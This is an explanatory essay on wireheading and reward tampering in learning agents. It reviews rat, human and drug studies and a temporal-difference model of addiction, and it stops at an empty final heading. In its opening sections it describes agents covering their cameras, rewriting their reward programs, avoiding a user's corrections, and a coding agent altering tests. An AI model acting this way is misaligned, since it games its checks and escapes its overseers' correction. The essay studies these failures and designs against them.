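# Wireheading in Agents with Abundant Resources, and Designs That Could Resist It

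## What wireheading means and how it differs from other reward failures

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent manipulates its own reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the designers meant the signal to track. The word comes from science fiction about people who feed an electric current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed it for machines that learn from reward and find a way to get the reward without doing the task. Writers on AI often compare these machines to drug users, and the two are similar in some ways. How far the comparison holds depends on exactly what each has done, so the terms need careful definition.

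An *agent* is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a household cleaning robot with wheels, a brush and a camera. A small program inside the robot inspects each camera image and outputs 1 if the image shows no dirt and 0 if it shows some. That number is the robot's *reward*, the score it receives for how well it is doing. The program is its *reward function*, the rule that turns what happened into a reward. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes behaviour more likely when higher reward follows it. A robot that starts out moving at random will come to brush more often if clean images tend to follow brushing. The owner wants a clean floor, and the reward is a proxy for that.

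The robot may also have a *world model*, an internal picture of how the world is and how its own actions change it. With one, it can predict, without trying either action, that brushing the corner will lead to a clean image and that putting a strip of tape across the lens will too. A *utility function*, which is often confused with a reward function, scores states of the world by how much the agent wants them. A utility function for cleaning would give 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one, whatever the camera showed. The two functions agree while the camera works and points at the floor. If there is tape on the lens and dirt on the floor, the reward is 1 and the utility is 0.

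Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, write the chain from world to reward in a way that shows where it can break. At time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which for the robot includes the condition of the floor. An observation function $O_t$ (the camera) turns the state into an observation $o_t$ (the image), and a reward function $R_t$ turns the observation into a reward $r_t$. Leaving chance aside:

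$$o_t = O_t(s_t), \qquad r_t = R_t(o_t).$$

The camera and program are physical things within the robot's reach, so they can change from one moment to the next, which is why $O$ and $R$ have subscripts. The owner hopes the robot will raise $r_t$ by improving $s_t$, but the robot could also raise $r_t$ by altering the camera, the image, the program or the number itself.

### Where the word comes from

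Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers", later retitled "Death by Ecstasy", appeared in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in January 1969 (SFF Remembrance, *Novella Review*, 2025). Its investigator, Gil Hamilton, finds an old friend dead of starvation in an armchair, with a grin on his face. A cord runs from a small cylinder in the dead man's head to the wall socket, and Hamilton calls the cylinder "a current addict's transformer" (extract on AbeBooks). Neuroscientists had known since 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate their own brains, and Niven imagined people stimulating theirs.

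The word "wirehead" may be a few years newer than the 1969 story, which many accounts credit with both the word and the idea. A contributor to *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, skimmed the story and found only "current addiction", but found "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", another Gil Hamilton story, from 1973. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gave no page. One reader's skim of a paperback is weak evidence, and who coined the word remains an open question.

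Majha and colleagues trace the AI sense to the rats and leave out the fiction. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) still uses that sense, applying it to learning agents that have a tampering action in addition to their ordinary ones. When applied to people, the word now covers more than wires. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* uses it for home-made addictive drugs as well as brain stimulation, and warns of a "reward-hacking epidemic". By contrast, *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a group that studies consciousness, tries to make a good case for the practice.

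### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

*Reward hacking*, the broadest term, means getting high reward in any way the designer did not intend. Suppose the robot learns to park in front of a spotless white wall. The camera and program work correctly, and the image contains no dirt, but the floor stays filthy. The robot has exploited the gap between the rule and what the owner wanted. Researchers also call this specification gaming. The standard example, which Majha and colleagues repeat, is a program for a boat-racing game that circled one spot to collect a stray reward and never reached the finish line.

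*Reward tampering* is reward hacking that changes the process producing the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest treatment. The designer of a reward function makes certain assumptions, typically that the agent will not interfere with the function's program or the feedback that trains it. In the paper's account, an agent tampers with its reward function when it causes one of those assumptions to fail.

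The most obvious target is the rule. The robot might rewrite its program so that every image earns 1, or overwrite the program's output. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to set its own score.

Tampering with the inputs leaves the reward rule unchanged but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Inputs also change for innocent reasons, such as when the robot turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the input and the relevant features of the world outside its intended range. They specify "relevant features" because a camera with a picture taped in front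 of it still accurately shows what is before the lens, but the image no longer reflects the state of the floor.

Feedback is a separate target, since designers often train a reward function from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. Suppose the owner can correct the robot's program whenever it mistakes a stain for a pattern in the carpet. A robot that keeps out of the owner's way, so that the correction never arrives, has touched neither camera nor program and has still tampered. Everitt and colleagues build a small grid world around this possibility. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

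$$r = w_d \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + w_r \times (\text{rocks in the area}).$$

The designers want diamonds, so the reward weight for diamonds, $w_d$, should be $+1$ and the weight for rocks, $w_r$, should be $-1$. By mistake, the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the weights. Two other squares flip the weights when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both weights to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

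That agent has tampered, but it still has work to do, because an empty goal area gives no reward. *Wireheading* is the narrower case in which the agent controls its reward directly, so that the reward no longer depends on the task at all. A robot whose rewritten program gives a reward of 1 for every image has done this, and so has a robot that writes 1 into the memory cell where its reward is stored. By this definition, wireheading is a kind of tampering, and tampering is a kind of hacking.

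The classification matters to designers because the failures need different fixes. A designer can deal with the robot at the white wall by writing a better rule, such as one that rewards it for visiting floors and leaving them clean. A better rule does not help against an agent that can replace rules because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, the original reward function cannot penalize the agent once a new one is in place. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction between ordinary reward hacking, which requires better specification, and wireheading, which requires a system whose agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

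Authors disagree, however, about what "wireheading" covers. Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the program or its output and treat false inputs as a separate problem, though they note that others use the word for the whole family of problems. Majha and colleagues include corrupted observations and even corrupted beliefs. For example, a robot that earns reward for *believing* the room is tidy might edit that belief. They also treat wireheading and specification gaming as separate kinds of misalignment, which they define as a divergence between an agent's goals and its designer's, and conjecture that there are no other kinds. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* calls wireheading a subset of reward hacking but describes reward hacking as the faithful measurement of the wrong thing, which seems to exclude wireheading. The press uses "reward hacking" for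 all of these problems. *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, explains the term with a coding agent that alters the tests instead of repairing the program, which is tampering by any of the definitions above.

One more term describes something done to an agent. *Reward hijacking* is the capture of an agent's reward system by a stimulus or an outside party, as a drug captures a person's. Wireheading is the agent's own act. A stranger who spikes someone's drink with an opioid has hijacked her reward system, and she has not wireheaded. (Majha and colleagues use "hijack" for what an agent does to its own signal, so the verb alone is no guide.)

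### Six hard cases

*The robot covers its camera.* This is input tampering, and it counts as wireheading too, because the robot has fixed its own reward at 1 regardless of the state of the floor. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly and would call this only input tampering. The reward of the robot parked at the wall doesn't depend on the floor either, but parking there isn't tampering, because the designers allowed for a camera that turns and not for one covered with tape. If they had assumed that the camera would always point at the floor, parking at the wall would be tampering as well.

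A chess program is wireheading if it writes a win into the record that determines its reward. Editing a record that is only a display for spectators earns no reward, so it isn't a reward failure. A harder case is a program that removes its opponent's queen from the file that stores the position and then wins on the board. This is certainly reward hacking, but whether it is tampering depends on whether the file is the game itself or only reports the game to the reward function, which we can't determine by watching the program. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that a bare description of states, actions and rewards does not determine whether tampering has occurred, so someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function.

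*A person takes heroin.* This counts as wireheading because the drug acts on the brain's reward system without any of the events that ordinarily activate it, such as a meal or good company. Everitt and colleagues and Majha and colleagues both offer pleasure-giving drugs as a human parallel. The parallel is imperfect because nobody designed the person, so "what the designers meant the signal to track" has to be replaced by either the biological function of the reward system or the person's own aims. Heroin taken for the rush fails by both standards. It may also become hijacking if the drug comes to govern the person's choices.

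*A person uses contraception.* Whether this is a failure depends on which of the two standards is used. If the function of sexual pleasure is reproduction, then sex with contraception gives the reward without the result, which makes it reward hacking of the white-wall kind. It involves no tampering, and so is not wireheading, because the pleasure comes from real sex with a real partner through an unaltered nervous system. By the person's own aims, nothing has failed, since she wanted the sex and did not want a child. Natural selection has no intentions, and even if it did, it would be odd to judge her by them.

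A person who enjoys a film is not wireheading, because she has not taken control of her reward signal. She knows that she is in a cinema, and her pleasure still depends on the film, which may bore her. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality as a real example of input tampering, reasoning that people build the headsets partly to fool their own reward functions about how interesting their circumstances are. A film does the same more weakly, but it comes close to input tampering only if the pleasure of drama is meant to reward being in dramatic circumstances. If following a story is one of the things she values, the film actually provides it.

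*A person trains herself to like exercise.* This is neither wireheading nor tampering, though of the six cases it looks most like tampering with the rule, because the same run now gives her more reward than before. *Wireheading Done Right* defines wireheads as beings who have changed their "reward architecture in order to be happy all the time". She has changed hers, but she still has to run to get the reward. She has also brought the reward closer to something she already wanted, her health, much as the user in the grid world corrects a program that gave reward for rocks. The classification would change if she trained herself to feel the glow of a long run without running.

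### What the human case could show about a machine

Everitt and colleagues argue that because people can see how an electrode or a drug adds to reward, there is no reason in principle why an advanced learning system "designed to maximize reward" could not see it too. That is hard to fault, but any conclusion that the system would act on this discovery rests on the assumption that it is designed to maximize reward. Plenty of people understand what heroin would do to their reward system and don't take it, which suggests that at least one kind of agent can understand the shortcut without wanting it.

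The cleaning robot differs from a person in ways that could make it either more or less prone to wireheading. Its reward is a number that adjusts which actions it will repeat. Training the robot on that number does not imply that it will come to want the number; it might want clean floors, or nothing at all. A person's reward system also has a chemistry that a drug can overwhelm, and the robot has no obvious counterpart. Before using a lever-pressing rat or a heroin user as evidence about the robot, one therefore has to ask what must be alike in the two: the role of reward in learning, the agent's access to the signal, or the wanting of the signal for its own sake.

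## What animals and people do with unlimited food, drugs or brain stimulation

Some rats do press a lever until they collapse, and some heroin users do give up everything else for the drug, but neither outcome is typical. Experimenters have obtained very different behaviour by moving an electrode a few millimetres, changing the drug, or putting another reward in the cage.

### Electrodes in rats

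James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, discovered brain stimulation reward by accident when a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received a current through an electrode in its brain. For their 1954 paper, they fitted 15 male rats with electrodes and put each one in a box with a lever that sent a brief current to its brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they kept the current available for three hours and turned it off for half an hour, to distinguish pressing for the current from pressing for other reasons. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, pressed at rates comparable to those for natural rewards.

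*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that with no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and the best-placed electrodes produced rates as high as 7,000 an hour. Olds also measured how much discomfort the rats would accept. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. The shock increased until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation endured far more painful shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without it.

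When Olds removed the time limit, how the rats behaved depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control eating, drinking and sex, continued "as long as physiological endurance permitted". One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down. One pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day. Olds took this to be real satiation, the weakening of a want once it has been met. In an earlier experiment with 76 electrodes, placed as randomly as the experimenters could manage, rats sought the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11, and did neither at 29.

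Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive, while those with septal electrodes went on eating. The rats could eat only during that hour, so time spent on stimulation left less time to eat. The result shows that a very hungry rat can prefer stimulation to food. People often cite it as evidence about unlimited reward, but it doesn't show that the same rat would starve if both levers were always available.

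*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) repeats an unpublished, second-hand story about macaques that gripped the stimulating device so hard that a mechanic on an air-force base had to use a landing-gear motor to pull it away. Olds's grid experiment is much better evidence of how strong the motivation can be.

### Electrodes in people

The human evidence comes from a small number of patients, all ill when they received their electrodes. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in the 1950s. His most famous patient, whom he called B-19, was a young man whose sexual orientation Heath was trying to change, an aim doctors now regard as unethical. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* quotes Heath's figures. B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his septal region 1,200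 times in one three-hour period, an average of once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested whenever Heath took the button away.

Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, but a high rate of pressing does not establish that stimulation is pleasurable. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who stimulated parts of their brains at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One favoured a button that made him feel he was about to recover a memory. The memory never came, and the experience left him irritable.

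Later work shows the gap between wanting and enjoying more clearly. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) found that hypothalamic stimulation made rats eat at least four times as much as usual. It did not increase the facial reactions rats show to sweet tastes, and if anything the rats gaped and shook their heads more, as they do at bitter tastes. Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) treated depressed patients by stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a region closely involved in motivation. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one said he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and intended to go, and he went the day after his operation. If stimulation can produce wanting with little or no pleasure, the absence of pleasure in a machine does not by itself invalidate the comparison with these animals.

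The most complete human case of compulsive self-stimulation is a 48-year-old woman whom Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. She had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and the current also gave her erotic sensations. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), when her use was heaviest she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but each time she demanded the stimulator back after a short break. So she kept using the device even though she understood what it was doing to her life and sometimes wanted to be without it. One patient in chronic pain isn't enough to show how common this is.

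### Drugs when there is little else to do

Bozarth and Wise (1985) ran the best-known study of unlimited drugs. They connected rats to intravenous lines and let them press a lever for cocaine or heroin around the clock for 30 days. By the end, 90 per cent of the cocaine rats had died, compared with 36 per cent of the heroin rats. The cocaine rats alternated between binges and short periods of abstinence, tended to stop grooming, and lost up to 47 per cent of their body weight. The heroin rats increased their intake gradually over the first two weeks but kept their weight and went on grooming.

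Those death rates measure how poisonous the drugs are as well as how much the rats wanted them. A rat that died of a cocaine binge might have taken less the following week if it had survived. *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a 1985 newspaper report, includes the experimenters' caution that their cocaine was purer than what people bought on the street. The contrast between the two groups is still striking, because both had unlimited access and only one deteriorated.

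The amount of cocaine rats take also depends on how long they have access to it. In an experiment published in *Science* and summarised by Times Higher Education, rats with one hour of access per session took low, steady amounts for many weeks, while rats with six hours took more and more. An animal's response to a small supply is therefore a poor guide to its response to a large one. This is probably the most worrying animal result for anyone reasoning about abundance, because the two groups differed only in how long they had access to the drug.

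### Drugs when there is an alternative

Bozarth and Wise's rats had almost no rewarding alternative to the drug. By contrast, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose, on each trial, either intravenous cocaine or water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred the sweet water. Neither higher doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed the preference. Saccharin has no calories, so the rats were not choosing it for nourishment.

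Rats do not seem to take drugs only for lack of something better. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) reports an experiment in which rats chose between heroin and sweet water. It notes that when the drug is cocaine, the share of rats preferring it stays fairly low. Long daily access to heroin raised the share preferring the drug, to about half among the rats that had taken the most.

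Social contact may be a better alternative to drugs than sugar is. Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press one lever for a drug, either methamphetamine or heroin, and another to open a door to a second rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the other rat over the drug, even if they had scored high on a scale of addiction-like behaviour. The preference weakened when the experimenters delayed the social contact or attached a foot shock to it. Social contact seems to have protected these rats because it was immediate and carried no penalty, so an alternative that comes later or carries a penalty may protect them much less.

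### Rat Park and its replications

The most famous claim about alternatives to drugs is older and less well supported. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada offered a sweetened morphine solution to rats housed together in a large enclosure, later known as Rat Park, and to rats in standard single cages. The caged rats drank a good deal of it, and the rats in the enclosure drank very little. Alexander concluded that rats in "quasi-normal conditions have very little appetite for opiates".

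Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989), in *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine*, pointed out two problems with the method. Drinking is a disputed measure of how rewarding a drug is, and a dominant rat in a shared enclosure might keep the others away from the tube. They therefore housed rats singly or in groups of ten, and took each rat out alone for two hours a day, five days a week, to press a lever for intravenous drugs. After five weeks, they compared these rats with seven others that could press only for salt water.

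| Drug | Housing | Number of rats | Pressing above salt-water level, week 1 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | Single | 22 | 63% | 91% |
| Heroin | Group | 17 | 35% | 82% |
| Cocaine | Single | 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Cocaine | Group | 14 | 50% | 64% |

Housing made no detectable difference to how much cocaine the rats took. The group-housed rats took less heroin in weeks two to four, but by week five the difference was no longer statistically significant. Bozarth and colleagues concluded that living in a group slows rats in learning to use heroin but does not prevent it. The slowing is well supported, but it is less certain that the group-housed rats caught up. A direct test of whether the gap between the groups changed over time was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with a modest difference that lasted.

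The experiment also did not recreate Rat Park. The group cage was 45 by 101 centimetres for ten rats, which gave each rat almost exactly as much floor space as a rat caged alone, while Alexander's rats had roughly ten times as much. More important, the rats were alone when they could press for the drug, because rats gnaw through each other's infusion lines. Rats in Rat Park could choose between morphine and their companions at any moment, and rats in the experiment of Venniro and colleagues could choose between two levers. The group-housed rats of Bozarth and colleagues had companions for 22 hours a day but could not choose them over heroin during the other two. Their result is good evidence that living with other rats does not remove the appeal of heroin, but it does not show what happens when rats can choose between the two.

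Attempts to repeat the original drinking experiment have also had mixed results. Petrie (1996) used a similar method but did not find the effect of housing, and suggested that genetic differences between batches of rats might be responsible. Rat Park is therefore weak evidence that a good environment prevents addiction. The choice experiments are much better evidence for a more limited version of this idea.

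The table also shows that after five weeks of daily access to cocaine, about a third of the rats were still pressing no more than rats do for salt water. The rats differed greatly in whether they took up the drug, even though all were male laboratory rats of one strain and similar age.

### How many people become dependent

People differ at least as much. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate what share of those who had ever tried a drug had at some time become dependent on it. The estimates were 32 per cent for tobacco, 23 per cent for heroin, 17 per cent for cocaine, 15 per cent for alcohol and 9 per cent for cannabis. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a later survey to project lifetime risk. Their estimates were similar for cocaine and cannabis, higher for alcohol and much higher for nicotine, at about two thirds.

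These percentages do not estimate what would happen if everyone had free access. People who try heroin are not a random sample of the population, and most of them have to find it, pay for it and hide it. Removing those obstacles could raise the share who become dependent. It would also bring in people who would not otherwise have tried it, and nobody knows how susceptible they would be.

The nearest thing to a natural experiment comes from the American army in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to get. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, followed enlisted men who came home in September 1971. She took one sample from all returning men and another from those whose urine had tested positive for drugs when they left. Almost half of the general sample had used heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth had become addicted there. Most of this group had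 not used narcotics before, so easy supply can lead many fairly ordinary young men under strain to use them and become addicted.

Of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, about 5 per cent relapsed into addiction within ten months of coming home, and about 12 per cent did so at any time in the first three years. Lack of access can't fully explain this low relapse rate, because around half of the formerly addicted men used heroin again in the United States, and most of those did not become addicted again. But heroin was more expensive, less pure and more dangerous to buy at home, and the men had also left the war and returned to families and jobs. Robins's study cannot separate these causes, but it does rule out the view that heroin addiction usually changes a person's motivation permanently.

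### Food in unlimited quantities

Food is the one strong reward that much of the population of rich countries can already have in almost any amount. Ultra-processed foods, which manufacturers make largely from refined ingredients and additives, are often suspected of providing reward without nourishment. In an unusually tightly controlled trial, Hall and colleagues (2019) admitted 20 adults to a research ward for four weeks and gave each person two weeks of ultra-processed meals and two weeks of minimally processed ones, in random order. They matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much or as little as they liked.

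Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, roughly a fifth more, and gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks. They lost the same amount on the other diet. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster but did not rate them as more pleasant. This again suggests that consumption can rise without a matching rise in enjoyment. However, the trial was not designed to find out why they ate more, and the softer, quicker-to-swallow food may explain much of the difference without any effect on the reward system.

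Hamano and colleagues (2024) had nine overweight men in Japan eat each kind of diet for a week. They found an even larger difference of about 800 calories a day, and the men chewed less on the ultra-processed diet. Dicken and colleagues (2025) ran a longer and more lifelike trial in England, in which 55 adults ate each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guidelines, and people lost weight on both, about 2 per cent on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. So processing made a difference in each trial, but a plentiful supply of ultra-processed food did not lead to weight gain when the food met ordinary nutritional standards. Even a person who eats 500 extra calories a day carries on with the rest of her life, unlike a rat that keeps pressing until it collapses.

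### Weakening the want

GLP-1 agonists, a class of drugs that includes semaglutide, change how much people want food, whereas the interventions described so far changed what was available. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They act on brain regions that regulate appetite and, at least at first, slow stomach emptying. Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12, and offered them unlimited food at meals at the end of each period. They ate 24 per cent less on semaglutide than on the placebo. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and better control over their eating, and showed less preference for fatty, energy-dense food.

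The effect lasts for as long as people take the drug. In a trial of 1,961 adults by Wilding and colleagues (2021), those on semaglutide lost 14.9 per cent of their body weight in 68 weeks, against 2.4 per cent on placebo, while living among the same shops and advertisements as before. A year after a subset of them stopped treatment, they had regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. The drug had evidently suppressed their desire for food while they took it, without lastingly changing their preferences.

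So far, the evidence that these drugs weaken desire is strong for food but less clear for other things. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or placebo to 48 people with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory test and reported less craving, but did not have fewer drinking days. Klausen and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested a related drug, exenatide, in a trial of 127 patients and found no overall reduction in heavy drinking.

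The success of these drugs shows that abundance does not have to lead to excess, even in people it has already harmed, if something restrains their desire. Some individuals do lose control when access is unlimited, and unlimited intravenous cocaine killed most rats that had nothing else to do. But heroin did less damage under the same conditions, most rats chose an immediate alternative over cocaine, and most men who had been addicted in Vietnam did not relapse at home. A forecast based on supply alone, for people or for anything that resembles them, leaves out most of the factors that decided these outcomes.

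## How a drug distorts the learning of value

Many neuroscientists think that a rat learns to press a lever for cocaine by a method programmers also use to train machines, and that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carries the signal that drives this learning. Cocaine and many other addictive drugs raise dopamine. If these drugs work by corrupting a learning rule that machines share, the comparison between drug users and machines rests on a specific mechanism.

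### The prediction error

The method is temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate, for each situation or *state*, of how much reward it can expect from then on. Each time it moves from one state to another, it compares what it received and now expects with what it expected before. The difference is the *prediction error*, written $\delta$:

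$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $s$ is the state the learner leaves, $s'$ is the state it enters, and $r$ is the reward it receives on the way. $V(s)$ is the *value* of $s$, the learner's current estimate of all the reward to come. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive $\delta$ means that things went better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, called the learning rate:

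$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta.$$

Suppose a light comes on, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows and ends the trial. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1 and $\gamma$ be 1, so there is no discounting. On the first trial the light has a value of 0, the error is 1, and the value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. The value eventually settles at 1, and the juice no longer causes an error. The light now causes one, because the animal can't tell when it will come on, and its arrival raises expected reward from about 0 to 1. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is $-1$.

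*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much this way. A monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received fruit juice as a reward. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded this way.

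An effect called *blocking* provides a sharper test. A rat first learns that food follows a light. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light many times, and food follows as before. When the rat later hears the sound alone, it behaves as if the sound predicted nothing. The light had already led it to expect the food, so there was no error to learn from. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) shone light into rats' brains to switch on dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), this artificial burst was enough to make the rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Dopamine can therefore cause learning as well as accompany it.

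Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also review results that the equation does not fit. Dopamine neurons differ from one another, and the pattern is clearest in those that connect to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simplest version of the theory implies no error. Supporters can explain this by assuming that value rises steeply near the goal. It is harder to explain why dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth, or why dopamine helps animals learn links between events that involve no reward. Some researchers now think dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions of reward. The argument about drugs can still hold under this view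 if animals learn value from some dopamine signals and a drug can imitate those signals.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

Juice stops producing a dopamine burst once the animal expects it. Cocaine acts on the chemistry of the brain directly, so it could raise dopamine however well the animal expects it. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), turned this idea into a model. In slightly simplified notation, the error on taking a drug becomes

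$$\delta = \max\{\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\,\},$$

where $D$ is the size of the surge that the drug produces and "max" selects the larger of the two quantities. However high $V(s)$ goes, $\delta$ never falls below $D$.

Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1, like the juice, and $D$ is 0.5, with the same learning rate of 0.1. The value rises quickly at first and passes 1 by the eleventh trial. After that the error stays at 0.5, so each further trial adds 0.05. Without the drug's surge, the error would turn negative and lower the value. No trial with the drug adds less than 0.05, so the value rises by at least 5 in every 100 trials. The table compares this with two natural rewards, one of 1 and one of 1.5.

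| Trials | Value of a natural reward of 1 | Value of a natural reward of 1.5 | Value of a drug with reward 1 and $D = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

For the first ten trials, the value of the drug is indistinguishable from that of the larger natural reward. After that, the value of the natural reward levels off at what the reward delivers, while the value of the drug bears no relation to what the drug delivers. By trial 100, the animal would tend to pass up a natural reward of 3 for a drug that gives it 1. Redish calls this irrational, and contrasts it with an economic theory of "rational addiction" in which users maximise their own utility but give too little weight to the distant future.

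Redish's simulated agent did not always choose the drug. It was more likely to do so the more often it had taken the drug before, and less likely the larger the alternative reward. He suggested that this could explain why vouchers help some people stop using cocaine, and predicted that vouchers would work best early on. When he raised the cost of each option, the agent cut back on the drug only about half as steeply as on natural rewards.

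Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value really grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. He reran the model with dopamine losing 1 per cent of its effect at each dose, and the values stayed finite. In the example above, the value would then level off a little above 5, which is still several times what the drug delivers.

### Testing the model

If the model is right, an experienced animal should show two dopamine bursts, one at the cue for cocaine and one when it receives the cocaine. Redish cites recordings from rats that show both. The review *Disordered gambling* calls the results of tests in people more equivocal.

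Blocking provides a more demanding test. Because cocaine always produces a positive error in the model, a new cue should gain value even if another cue already fully predicts the cocaine. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this with two groups of rats that poked their noses into a hole for cocaine. One group heard a tone with every injection, and the other got no signal. Then both groups received a tone and a light with each injection. Afterwards, only the rats that had not heard the tone in the first stage would press a lever just to turn on the light. For the others, the tone had blocked learning about the light, as it would have with food.

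This result is strong evidence against the claim that the brain always learns from cocaine as if it were better than expected. It does not rule out a version of the model in which $D$ is small or shrinks quickly, because the light might then have gained too little value for the test to detect. The result is also puzzling given the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, in which an artificial dopamine burst did overcome blocking. Timing may partly explain the difference. That experiment could deliver a brief burst at the moment of reward, whereas cocaine prolongs dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it, and a long rise may not affect learning in the same way as a short burst.

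The model also has trouble explaining the choice experiments. If the value of cocaine kept growing, rats with heavy cocaine experience should come to prefer it to sweet water, and most do not. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* also suggests that how hard rats work for cocaine can exaggerate how much they value it. Rats had to make more responses for each successive reward, and the experimenters recorded the point at which they gave up. When the experimenters added a ten-minute pause after each reward, long enough for cocaine's stimulant effect to wear off, rats gave up on cocaine at about the same point as on sweet water. The stimulant effect had apparently caused some of their earlier persistence.

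*Disordered gambling* raises a different objection. Redish's mechanism requires a substance that raises dopamine chemically, but people become addicted to gambling, which involves no substance. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, criticises such models for neglecting the psychological and social causes of addiction. Redish's claim was narrower than these objections might suggest, since he presented $D$ as one of several effects of drugs. His model remains a clear account of how a learning system could come to overvalue something, but the evidence that cocaine does this to rats is mixed.

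### Wanting and liking

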